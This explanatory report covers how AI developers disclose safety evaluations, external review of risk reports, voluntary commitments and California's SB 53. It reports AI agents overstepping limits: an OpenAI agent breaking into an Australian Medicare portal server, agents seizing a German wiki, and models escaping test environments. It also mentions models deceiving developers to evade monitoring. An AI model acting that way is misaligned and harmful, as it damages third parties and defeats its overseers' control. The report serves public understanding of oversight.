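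AI test results in general often lack the details needed to repeat the test. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a system that gathers published results in one format and shows whether the publisher stated the necessary settings, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score and whether other scores are comparable. Of about 102,000 results from 5,816 models, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than a 5% tolerance about half the time.

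That last figure is a good reason not to rely on a single company's number. But the collection covers benchmarks of all kinds, so the percentages don't measure how well developers report dangerous capabilities in particular. The system can also only flag missing details, which someone at the company must then supply. The STREAM standard for biological tests has the same limitation.

Outside testers leave things out too. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports omitted the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model.

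### How external review works

Readers who can't see the evidence may be able to rely on a reviewer who has seen it. How much they can rely on the review depends on who chose the reviewer, what the reviewer saw, who could remove material and who published the result. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and appears to be the latest, has rules on all four.

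Anthropic chooses the reviewer after consulting its board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice. The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people doing the review can't have close personal relationships with Anthropic's staff. Anthropic also says it should not pick teams whose income and reputation depend entirely on companies like itself.

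Anthropic gives the reviewer the risk report and removes only what it must withhold to obey the law or protect its legal rights. It can split the report among several reviewers, so it's possible that nobody outside the company will read all of it. Anthropic expects to answer some follow-up questions but doesn't promise access to the underlying data. However, when METR reviewed a pilot report on sabotage in 2025, it received internal documents, including a critical draft by one of Anthropic's own teams, and interviewed key employees.

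Anthropic decides what to remove from the public version. It may remove material for reasons such as legal requirements, intellectual property, public safety or personal privacy. It must disclose that each redaction exists and aims to give a brief reason. The reviewer then judges whether the redactions are reasonable and whether they hide anything relevant to a disagreement.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the use of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions. With that assurance, readers can mostly ignore the gaps. METR couldn't give the same assurance in November about AI research at Anthropic, where the redactions covered most of METR's best evidence.

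Reviewers publish their own findings, which Anthropic asks for within 30 days. They must keep confidential information secret but may otherwise write what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

If Anthropic misjudges a model, these rules may not require the external review that could catch the mistake. Anthropic has to complete a review only if a report covers a model that has crossed its threshold for automated AI research and the redactions prevent outsiders from judging the conclusions. The Trust can also request a review. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, and in August it decided that none had. METR reviewed two chapters of that report anyway and thought it plausible that the models had already crossed it.

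A review can also improve the report. Anthropic revised its report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 while METR (2026) was reviewing it. METR published reviews of both versions and explained how they differed, so readers can see what the review changed.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company and give them access similar to that of employees. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman promised to do the same. Later that month, six companies, including Google and Meta, signed a voluntary White House document committing them to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

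Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, a consulting firm whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays for this work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture may also not qualify to review a risk report under Anthropic's own policy, which rules out organisations with a financial interest in the company.

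Anthropic's agreement with METR is more convincing. Reuters reported its terms on 15 October in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a few days after revealing that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes many of the terms. The table compares some of both companies' arrangements.

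| Evaluator | Company | Work and access | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six people with access similar to that of Anthropic's risk staff, but not to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Its findings, with narrow redactions that it can dispute in public |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | A review of the August chapter on chemical and biological weapons | Only what Anthropic approves |
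| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people for four months, studying whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions | Two reports, with confidential information removed at OpenAI's request |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Nothing about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Analysis of what happens inside models during training | Some lessons, though the findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

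METR will also look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward.

thezvi welcomes OpenAI's agreements but thinks they fall well short of Altman's promise. They are short pilots, the evaluators can't read the company's internal messages on Slack, and OpenAI limits which staff they may speak to. None of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. This criticism is fair, since an employee could learn far more than these terms allow. The projects may still produce valuable findings, and OpenAI could widen the access later.

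Under one of Apollo's terms, Apollo can publish important information from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that OpenAI had refused to confirm something, but not what it was. A refusal is a warning sign but not proof that OpenAI is hiding a problem, since an honest company might refuse because the employee was mistaken.

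Employees may also be afraid to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but either way, staff now have a reason to be careful about what they tell evaluators.

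### What review can't fix

A reviewer who depends on a company for access has a reason to avoid offending it, even if the company doesn't pay the reviewer. METR takes no payment from developers and announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it doesn't need a company's goodwill for funding. But it still needs companies to give it access, and Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that external evaluators often get limited access to models, limited information and little time.

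Companies have legitimate reasons to be cautious about giving evaluators employee-level access, since it creates another place from which a thief could steal their secrets. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public AI models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

Time is a harder problem, because reviewers need enough of it to be thorough, but a review that takes too long may be out of date. METR's reviews of the August risk report came out on 20 October and 5 November, 67 and 83 days after Anthropic published it. Anthropic's policy envisages a review completed in 30 days, but METR's reviewers might not have been able to understand the evidence on AI research in that time. Embedding evaluators in the company helps, since they can start before it has finished writing the report.

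Reviewers also can't overcome the scientific limits of the tests. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very hard to know whether results are informative about a model outside the specific settings of the test. Even if an evaluator confirms that a company ran its tests honestly, the model may behave differently in a hospital or a bank.

A reviewer also can't check evidence that the company never collected. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so nobody could have verified its rate in the April 2025 GPT-4o update before launch. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's February risk report left out the platforms where the company's filters weren't running, so a reviewer could have approved every sentence about the filters and still missed the gap. An evaluator inside the company has a better chance of noticing such an omission and can sometimes run the missing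 test, if the agreement allows it. Even a legally required audit would miss the problem if the auditor checked only the claims the company had chosen to make.

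## How much do developers disclose when nothing compels them?

Until recently, no law specified which tests AI companies had to run or what they had to publish about them. But many companies had made public promises, which anyone can compare with what the companies then did.

### Two sets of promises

In July 2023 several companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments with President Biden's administration. The sixth, as set out in The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), was to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report should contain the developer's safety evaluations, the model's serious limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of attempts to make it misbehave. Companies could leave out findings on dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible.

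The promise applies only to models more powerful than "the current industry frontier", examples of which include GPT-4 and Claude 2. It is unclear what date "current" refers to. If it means July 2023, the promise covers every leading model since then. If it means the day of release, a company has promised a report only when its new model is more powerful than everything already on the market. The promise also sets no deadline for the report.

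Sixteen companies made broader promises at the Seoul summit in May 2024. AGORA archives the full text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025, and to say at what point a risk would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below that point.

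They also promised to be open with the public about how they did this, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They said they would share the more sensitive details with trusted bodies, such as their home governments, "as appropriate". Each company decides what is appropriate or disproportionate, so outsiders can rarely prove that a company has broken its promise.

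### Late reports, missing reports

At the Bletchley summit in 2023, four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of the four had not yet given AISI the agreed access by late April 2024.

In spring 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published anything about the model's safety tests, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. Google said that the first release was experimental and that a model card would follow when the model became generally available. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so would not get a separate card.

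OpenAI's explanation is defensible under the narrower reading of the White House promise, since the company was already selling stronger reasoning models. Google's is weaker, because an experimental model that the public can use has the same abilities as a finished one. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* mentions the defence that the companies never promised to publish on launch day. It objects that for weeks nobody outside the company could tell whether Google had tested the model or what it had found, and that objection holds whether or not Google broke its promise.

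Chinese developers publish much less. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The Indian Express reports that 31 of them, or 3.6%, had a published safety result that SemiAnalysis could match to the specific model. Only nine had one by launch day.

SemiAnalysis counted a specific result for a named model as a safety disclosure if it covered toxicity, privacy, refusals, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) or dangerous capabilities. It did not count general statements that a company had tested a model or trained it to be safe. It found no safety disclosure for 813 of the releases, though the companies may have tested some of them privately.

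The 3.6% figure is easy to misuse because SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies, which have published reports for some of their major launches but also release many lesser models. The count also goes back to 2021, so it probably includes many small or specialised models that nobody would expect to come with a long report. More worryingly, SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model together with public tests covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. That finding concerns the models that matter most, and minor releases don't affect it.

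### Grading the companies

The best-known attempt to compare AI companies broadly is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose summer edition came out in July. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June. It used public documents and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades.

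| Company | Overall grade | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D |
| xAI | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | D- |

The three leaders did better on sharing information than overall, so they seem to be better at describing their risks than at controlling them. Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu) had both signed the Seoul commitments. More than a year after the deadline, the index recorded that Z.ai had not published a safety framework, and recommended that Mistral publish a full one.

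Readers can use the grades to tell the top of the table from the bottom, but not to make much finer distinctions. Each expert chose how to weight the evidence, and the institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't see whether the experts agreed. The difference between Z.ai's score of 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud's 0.87, out of a possible 4.3, is too small to matter. The index also added two indicators since the previous edition, on safety incidents and military use, so OpenAI's fall from C+ to C could reflect worse conduct or tougher criteria.

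The "information sharing" category also covers more than what companies disclose about their models. It includes whether a company answered the institute's own survey, how it lobbied on safety laws, and whether it endorsed a public statement on superintelligence in October 2025. A company could therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the institute about policy, even if it published everything it knew about its models.

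Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the text of twelve companies' published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

A low score against nuclear power's standards is unsurprising, since that industry has had decades to develop its methods. The study also compares companies with their peers, which is fairer. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

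The study measures what companies wrote, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents. Still, the wording explains why compliance is hard to judge. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" an important step such as pausing development, and nobody can show that a company broke a promise to consider something. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments became weaker in later versions without a clear justification, although the Seoul signatories had promised to explain such changes publicly.

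### What a company gains and loses

Companies have reasons to publish even when no law requires it. A hospital or bank choosing between models will want to know how each one fails, and a company that admits faults may be easier to believe when it reports good news. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public assessments, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or their relations with regulators.

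Disclosure can also shape the law. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, and that ideas in these voluntary policies later informed laws in California, New York and the European Union. A company has little to change when the law requires what it already does, which gives it a selfish reason to publish, but the public still benefits.

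Disclosure can hurt a developer more than it helps. The Future of Life Institute describes a growing wave of lawsuits in which families accuse AI companies of wrongful death, and a published admission that a model had a known fault would help their case. Good evidence is also slow to gather. Anthropic complains that laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models come out before the results do, so a company that waited for them would fall behind. Publishing some details, such as what speeds up research, would also help competitors.

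Voluntary disclosure also penalises the developers that search hardest for incidents. Suppose two developers each had ten incidents last year in which a model broke out of its test environment. One searches all its records and publishes ten. The other searches a tenth of its records, finds one and publishes that. The second developer looks ten times as safe to a casual reader, and a developer that never searched would appear to have had no incidents.

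The unravelling argument fails for AI partly because readers can't tell whether a developer that reports no incidents looked and found none or didn't look. It would help if developers published how many test runs they checked. Anthropic said it had reviewed 141,006 runs when it found its three break-ins, or about one in 47,000. A rival that reports no incidents should have to say how many runs it checked before anyone gives it credit.

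### Warning or advertisement?

Many people suspect that warnings about dangerous AI are a form of marketing. A company that calls its model too powerful to release is also telling investors and customers that it has the most powerful model. Such a warning is easy to write, and it may persuade governments that only a few responsible companies, including the one giving the warning, can be trusted with the technology.

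It is reasonable to suspect a company's motives, but they don't settle whether its claims are true. Carmakers advertise their crash-test results, which are still informative because someone else runs the tests. Similarly, AISI's tests provided an independent check on some of Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview.

Warning the public about a model can also hurt the company that made it. A company that restricts a model gives up sales, at least for a while, and if it calls the model a security risk, a government may agree and intervene. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Claude Fable 5 within days of its release in June, citing national security. Nobody has shown that Anthropic's earlier warnings led to that order, but a company that only wanted publicity would have taken a large risk by issuing them.

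Warnings that require no sacrifice from the developer are easier to find. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. The institute points out that each would stop only if well-resourced rivals in several countries stopped at the same time on verifiable terms, and that none offered to go first. The position may be sincere, since a lone pause might achieve little. But a company gives up nothing by taking it, so the public can learn almost nothing from it about how worried the company is.

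Perhaps the best sign of candor is whether a report includes dangers that don't make the product look good. Saying that a model can find flaws in every major browser makes it sound impressive. Admitting that filters were off for eleven months on a platform with 50,000 users, as Anthropic roughly did in August, only makes the company look careless. A company that publishes both kinds of finding is more credible when it reports the first kind.

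### The rewrite of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to require specific safeguards once a model reached a given level of ability. The company described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without those safeguards, which implied that it would pause if it couldn't build them in time.

The third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pause. Anthropic committed on its own to keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. It moved harder measures, such as security strong enough to stop a state from stealing its models, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. In return, it promised regular risk reports and a "Frontier Safety Roadmap", a list of nonbinding public goals that it will grade itself on.

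*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, notes that the old policy had an escape clause in a footnote. From the second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections. The promise to pause was therefore conditional, though many readers had not taken it that way.

Anthropic gives three reasons for the change. First, the thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected, because its models could pass the quick biology tests but this was not strong evidence that the danger was high. Second, American politics had turned against regulation. Third, some of the measures might be impossible for one company to take, since the research organisation RAND judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" for anybody.

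Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, also argues that tougher consequences make risk assessments less honest. Suppose the evidence leaves a company's experts evenly split on whether a model has crossed a threshold. If "yes" means stopping work for a year or more and "no" means carrying on as before, everyone involved has a strong reason to find arguments for "no". If a risk report triggers no automatic penalty, the company can simply state how large the risk is.

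Karnofsky also denies that a pause by Anthropic alone would have worked as an alarm. He expects it would have made the company look deluded in the present climate, while its rivals raised more money and hired its staff. He thinks fixed promises are dangerous when nobody can say in advance when keeping them would be wise, and that a company gets more done by aiming for hard but reachable goals. On this view, leaving in place a promise that Anthropic did not intend to honour would have misled the public more than dropping it.

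The critics reply that the old policy was meant to have that consequence. They argue that a company under commercial pressure will always find reasons to continue, and that the policy mattered because it was supposed to hold even when those reasons looked persuasive. In their view, if Anthropic can rewrite a commitment just as it starts to constrain the company, it was never really committed. Some say employees had told them the policy was binding, and that people had made career decisions on that understanding.

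They also doubt that candour will prompt anyone to act. A pause would have been a believable sign that the danger was serious, because it would have required a sacrifice. Williams and Freund, who are fairly positive about the rewrite overall, concede that a report which calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies release "will not trigger the same reaction". Readers may get used to such reports. And if the obstacle is that no company can act alone, Anthropic's own logic implies that it should be campaigning much harder for laws that bind every company.

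Events since February provide some evidence for both sides. In August Anthropic raised its ratings for misalignment and for known chemical and biological weapons, and admitted to failures that its previous report had missed. As Karnofsky predicted, the company reported less comfortable findings when less depended on them. But Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and the higher ratings did not visibly delay it.

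The threshold for automated research fits Karnofsky's argument less well. Under the new policy, crossing it mainly commits Anthropic to pursue the goals in its roadmap, a far milder consequence than a pause. Yet the company still told the public that it had not reached a twofold speedup, when its private central estimate was just below twofold. Fixed penalties therefore can't be the only thing that makes a company reluctant to declare a threshold crossed, and reputation, competition and the prospect of new laws are enough to do so.

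Karnofsky is probably right that Anthropic would not have paused, and a false promise is worse than none. But the critics are right about the policy that replaced that promise, which gives the public better information but leaves others to act on it. In February, nobody in Washington seemed likely to do so. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, and its reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost".

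### The email to Canberra

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent was looking for figures on public spending on medicines during an internal test. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it turned to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the portal's server and read both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

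Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government later gave to parliament.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach after reviewing billions of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, which runs Medicare |
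| 11 September | Staff see the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |

OpenAI's delay lasted 84 days, and the company knew of the problem for at least 29 of them. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI told reporters that it had spent the time after the discovery "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking was necessary, since a false alarm would have wasted Services Australia's time. But a short first notice would have let the agency close the hole while OpenAI kept investigating.

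The government was also slow, taking nine days to get the news from the inbox to the prime minister's office. During that time the agency's security chief wrote that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing about the breach without mutual agreement. What the public learned therefore depended on two organisations that both had reason to be embarrassed.

On 16 September, six days after its email, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* and six reports of models behaving badly. The Australian case was not among them. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a little more investigation within twelve. Complex cases, including those that may require telling a third party, go on a "slow track" with no fixed timetable.

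Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that OpenAI intends to publish a first notice in slow-track cases "as soon as possible". Letting a victim repair a flaw before it becomes public makes sense for security. But the victim needs to be told by a deadline, and OpenAI's framework has the loosest timing for incidents that harm somebody outside the company. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the European code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, allows five days for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach to the authorities.

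The framework was partly a response to bad publicity. Reuters had revealed in early September that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring, and that company officials had known and decided not to disclose it. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* reports OpenAI's explanation that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already described. OpenAI also says that its six reports are not a complete list and do not show how often such behaviour occurs. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from them whether the problem is getting worse.

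### What Congress asked Anthropic

On 10 August, Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, led a letter from several members asking Anthropic for details and logs of its three break-ins. Anthropic answered two weeks later. In his reply of 2 September, Casar (2026) called the answer "insufficient" and listed what was missing.

Anthropic had not said how many times in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its permitted environment, or whether it had told anyone affected. It had not fully explained which models and what period the 141,006 reviewed runs covered, or whether it could now rule out further incidents. Without those answers, the rate of one in 47,000 means very little, because the rate for the newest models could be many times higher if most of the runs came from older models that rarely try to break out.

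Casar also raised Anthropic's claim that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented all three incidents. That may well be true, but outsiders could not test it without the logs, which Anthropic had not released. The logs might expose weaknesses in the organisations that the models attacked. That is a fair reason not to publish them, but a much weaker reason for refusing to show them in confidence to a few members of Congress or their technical staff.

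The letter gives one side of an argument. Casar wrote it to put pressure on Anthropic, which had agreed to let METR independently review the incidents. Even so, the letter shows how little a legislator can do with only a request. Casar set a deadline of 15 September for full answers, but Anthropic faced no penalty for missing it.

### Which gaps a law could close

Voluntary reporting has achieved more than its critics usually admit. No AI company had published a safety framework before September 2023, but twelve had two years later. Anthropic says its own policy led it to build better filters against weapons requests. Disclosure by one company has also prompted checks at another. Anthropic, for example, began searching its test records two days after OpenAI admitted to the Hugging Face attack. Nearly everything the public knows about the dangerous abilities of leading models began with reports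 that companies chose to write or tests they chose to permit.

Several of the failures would persist under any law. Anthropic could not have reported its April break-in before noticing it, roughly three months later. A legal duty also would not make an ambiguous biology test conclusive or get an Australian official to read the inbox sooner.

Other problems arise because developers are free to choose what they disclose. Google could publish late because no one had set a deadline, and OpenAI could decide that GPT-4.1 didn't need a report because no one else had the power to define which models did. Companies that never took part, or that signed in Seoul and then published no framework, lost some reputation at most. Anthropic could replace its central promise without anyone's permission. The Australian government and Casar had to ask for information that the companies had not volunteered.

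## What do the laws require developers to disclose?

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026, turned several of the industry's voluntary promises into legal duties. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union also has rules for the most powerful models, but most of the evidence they produce goes to officials rather than the public.

### Who has to report in California

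AGORA's text of *California SB 53* (2025) applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Later training counts towards the total, so a developer that uses 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning exceeds the threshold, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26.

The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. A smaller company with an equally powerful model must still publish a basic notice at release, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the law's fines apply only to large developers, so a smaller one risks little by ignoring these duties.

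Before training starts, a company can work out how much computing power it will use, so it knows whether the law will apply. But computing power is a poor measure of danger, because training a model of a given strength takes less of it every year, and a future model as dangerous as today's could fall below the threshold. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions. An earlier draft let the attorney general make rules, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025), but in the final version only the legislature can act on the recommendations.

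### What the public gets

A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, the developer's capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and how it manages the risks of internal use. The developer may weaken the framework, but it must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

The developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. A large developer's report must include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card containing this information meets the requirement.

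These rules address the excuses that Google and OpenAI gave in spring 2025 for releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 without a report. Under SB 53, a report is due as soon as outsiders can use a model, whatever the company calls the release. Whether a model counts as frontier depends on the amount of computing power used to train it.

However, the law doesn't specify what a summary must contain. Developers don't have to publish sample questions, a human baseline, the number of attempts or the result that would have changed their conclusion. The law only encourages them to match the industry's best practice. A large developer could probably comply with two pages that state only its conclusions, which would leave readers unable to do most of the checks that Stein-Perlman did.

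Developers may also redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Developers don't need an agency's approval to redact, but a prosecutor could later ask to see the redacted text.

### What goes only to the state

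Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

Incident reports are exempt too. A developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the same office. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

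- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model), and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

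The first definition is narrow. If thieves copied the weights of a model like Mythos 5.2, they could remove its safeguards and use it as they liked, but under that definition the developer wouldn't have to report the theft until somebody was hurt, when the warning would be much less useful.

The office must produce an anonymised summary of incidents every year, starting in January 2027. It can also leave out trade secrets and security details, so the public may learn little more than the number of incidents and their general type.

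### One model from training to release

Suppose a large developer trains an imaginary model called Heron in California. The table shows what SB 53 alone would require it to disclose.

| Month | What happens | What the state learns | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Training begins | Nothing about Heron | Only the company's general framework |
| April | Staff start using Heron to write software | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally within three months | Nothing |
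| May | During a test, Heron breaks into another company's server and copies some code, but nobody is hurt | Probably nothing | Probably nothing |
| June | Outside specialists evaluate Heron | Nothing more | Nothing |
| August | Heron goes on sale | The public report | The transparency report, with summaries of the risk assessments |
| October | The developer loses control of Heron, and someone is injured | An incident report within 15 days | Perhaps a line in an anonymised annual summary |

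The public first hears of Heron in August, four months after staff began using it, and the August report doesn't have to mention the May break-in. If the company updates Heron in September, its own framework determines whether the change is substantial enough to need a new report. OpenAI expected its failed GPT-4o update of April 2025 to be subtle, so a similar update today might not need a new report.

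### Which dangers count

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

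Chemical and biological weapons fit this definition well. The law excludes information that people can easily find elsewhere, just as measures of uplift do.

The definition covers cyberattacks much less completely, because it leaves out most attacks that people direct. Suppose a criminal gang uses a model's advice to attack 100 hospitals and causes $20 million of damage at each, or $2 billion in total. The risk of such a campaign probably falls outside the law, because people supervised the attacks and no single attack caused $1 billion of damage. The law does cover attacks carried out without human help, which are the kind OpenAI's Critical threshold describes.

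AI research automation isn't on the list. A company could double the speed of its research without creating a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. The subject can still come up indirectly, because developers must manage the risks of internal use, including the risk of models getting around oversight. But the law would not have required Anthropic to publish an estimate of how much AI has sped up its research, and the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk may not apply to claims about research speed.

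Sycophancy falls almost entirely outside the disclosure requirements. It involves no weapon, no crime committed by the model and no escape from control, and its harm is spread over millions of conversations. Even if an update that made a model more flattering led 50,000 people to make seriously bad decisions, those decisions would not count as a single incident. SB 53 therefore doesn't require developers to test for sycophancy or publish how often it occurs.

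Other state laws come closer. Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026) describes rules on "companion" chatbots in California, New York and other states, which address emotional manipulation and mental health risks. These laws generally make companies tell users they are talking to an AI, a kind of notice that had no detectable effect in the experiment by Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues.

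### Alarming behaviour that nobody has to report

No US federal law deals specifically with what companies must disclose when an AI model misbehaves, according to a Reuters explainer published by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA on 16 September 2026. A company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to tell the public unless the behaviour exposes data, affects investors, harms consumers or falls under industry-specific rules.

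General laws cover some consequences. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal information. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can act against a company that misrepresents the safety of its products. These laws apply only when investors, customers or other people are affected in some way, so a company whose model tries to escape and fails may not have to report the attempt to anyone.

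California's law leaves much of this gap open. An OpenAI agent's break-in to the Australian Medicare portal probably didn't count as a critical safety incident, because no injury or catastrophic loss followed and it isn't clear that the agent deceived OpenAI. The attack on Hugging Face is harder to classify, because agents that evade their developer's controls might meet the fourth definition. But Governor Newsom's executive order of 18 September asked for advice on adding "loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack", according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026). This request suggests that the law doesn't clearly cover them.

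Under a broader definition, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare breach to both states before it sent its email on 10 September. It had recorded the breach by 12 August, so New York's 72-hour deadline would have passed by 15 August and California's 15-day deadline by 27 August. But neither law would have required OpenAI to tell the Australian agency whose server was open.

The high bar for reporting incidents was part of a compromise. Newsom had vetoed a tougher bill in 2024 that would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that advocates of stricter rules now want the bar lowered to cover the recent hackings. The bar should arguably stay fairly high, because an office that received reports of every odd event in testing could miss the serious ones. But a rule that covered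 unauthorised access to systems outside the company would add few reports and catch the cases that matter most.

### Employees who speak up

SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers. A developer may not punish or silence them if they reasonably believe that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

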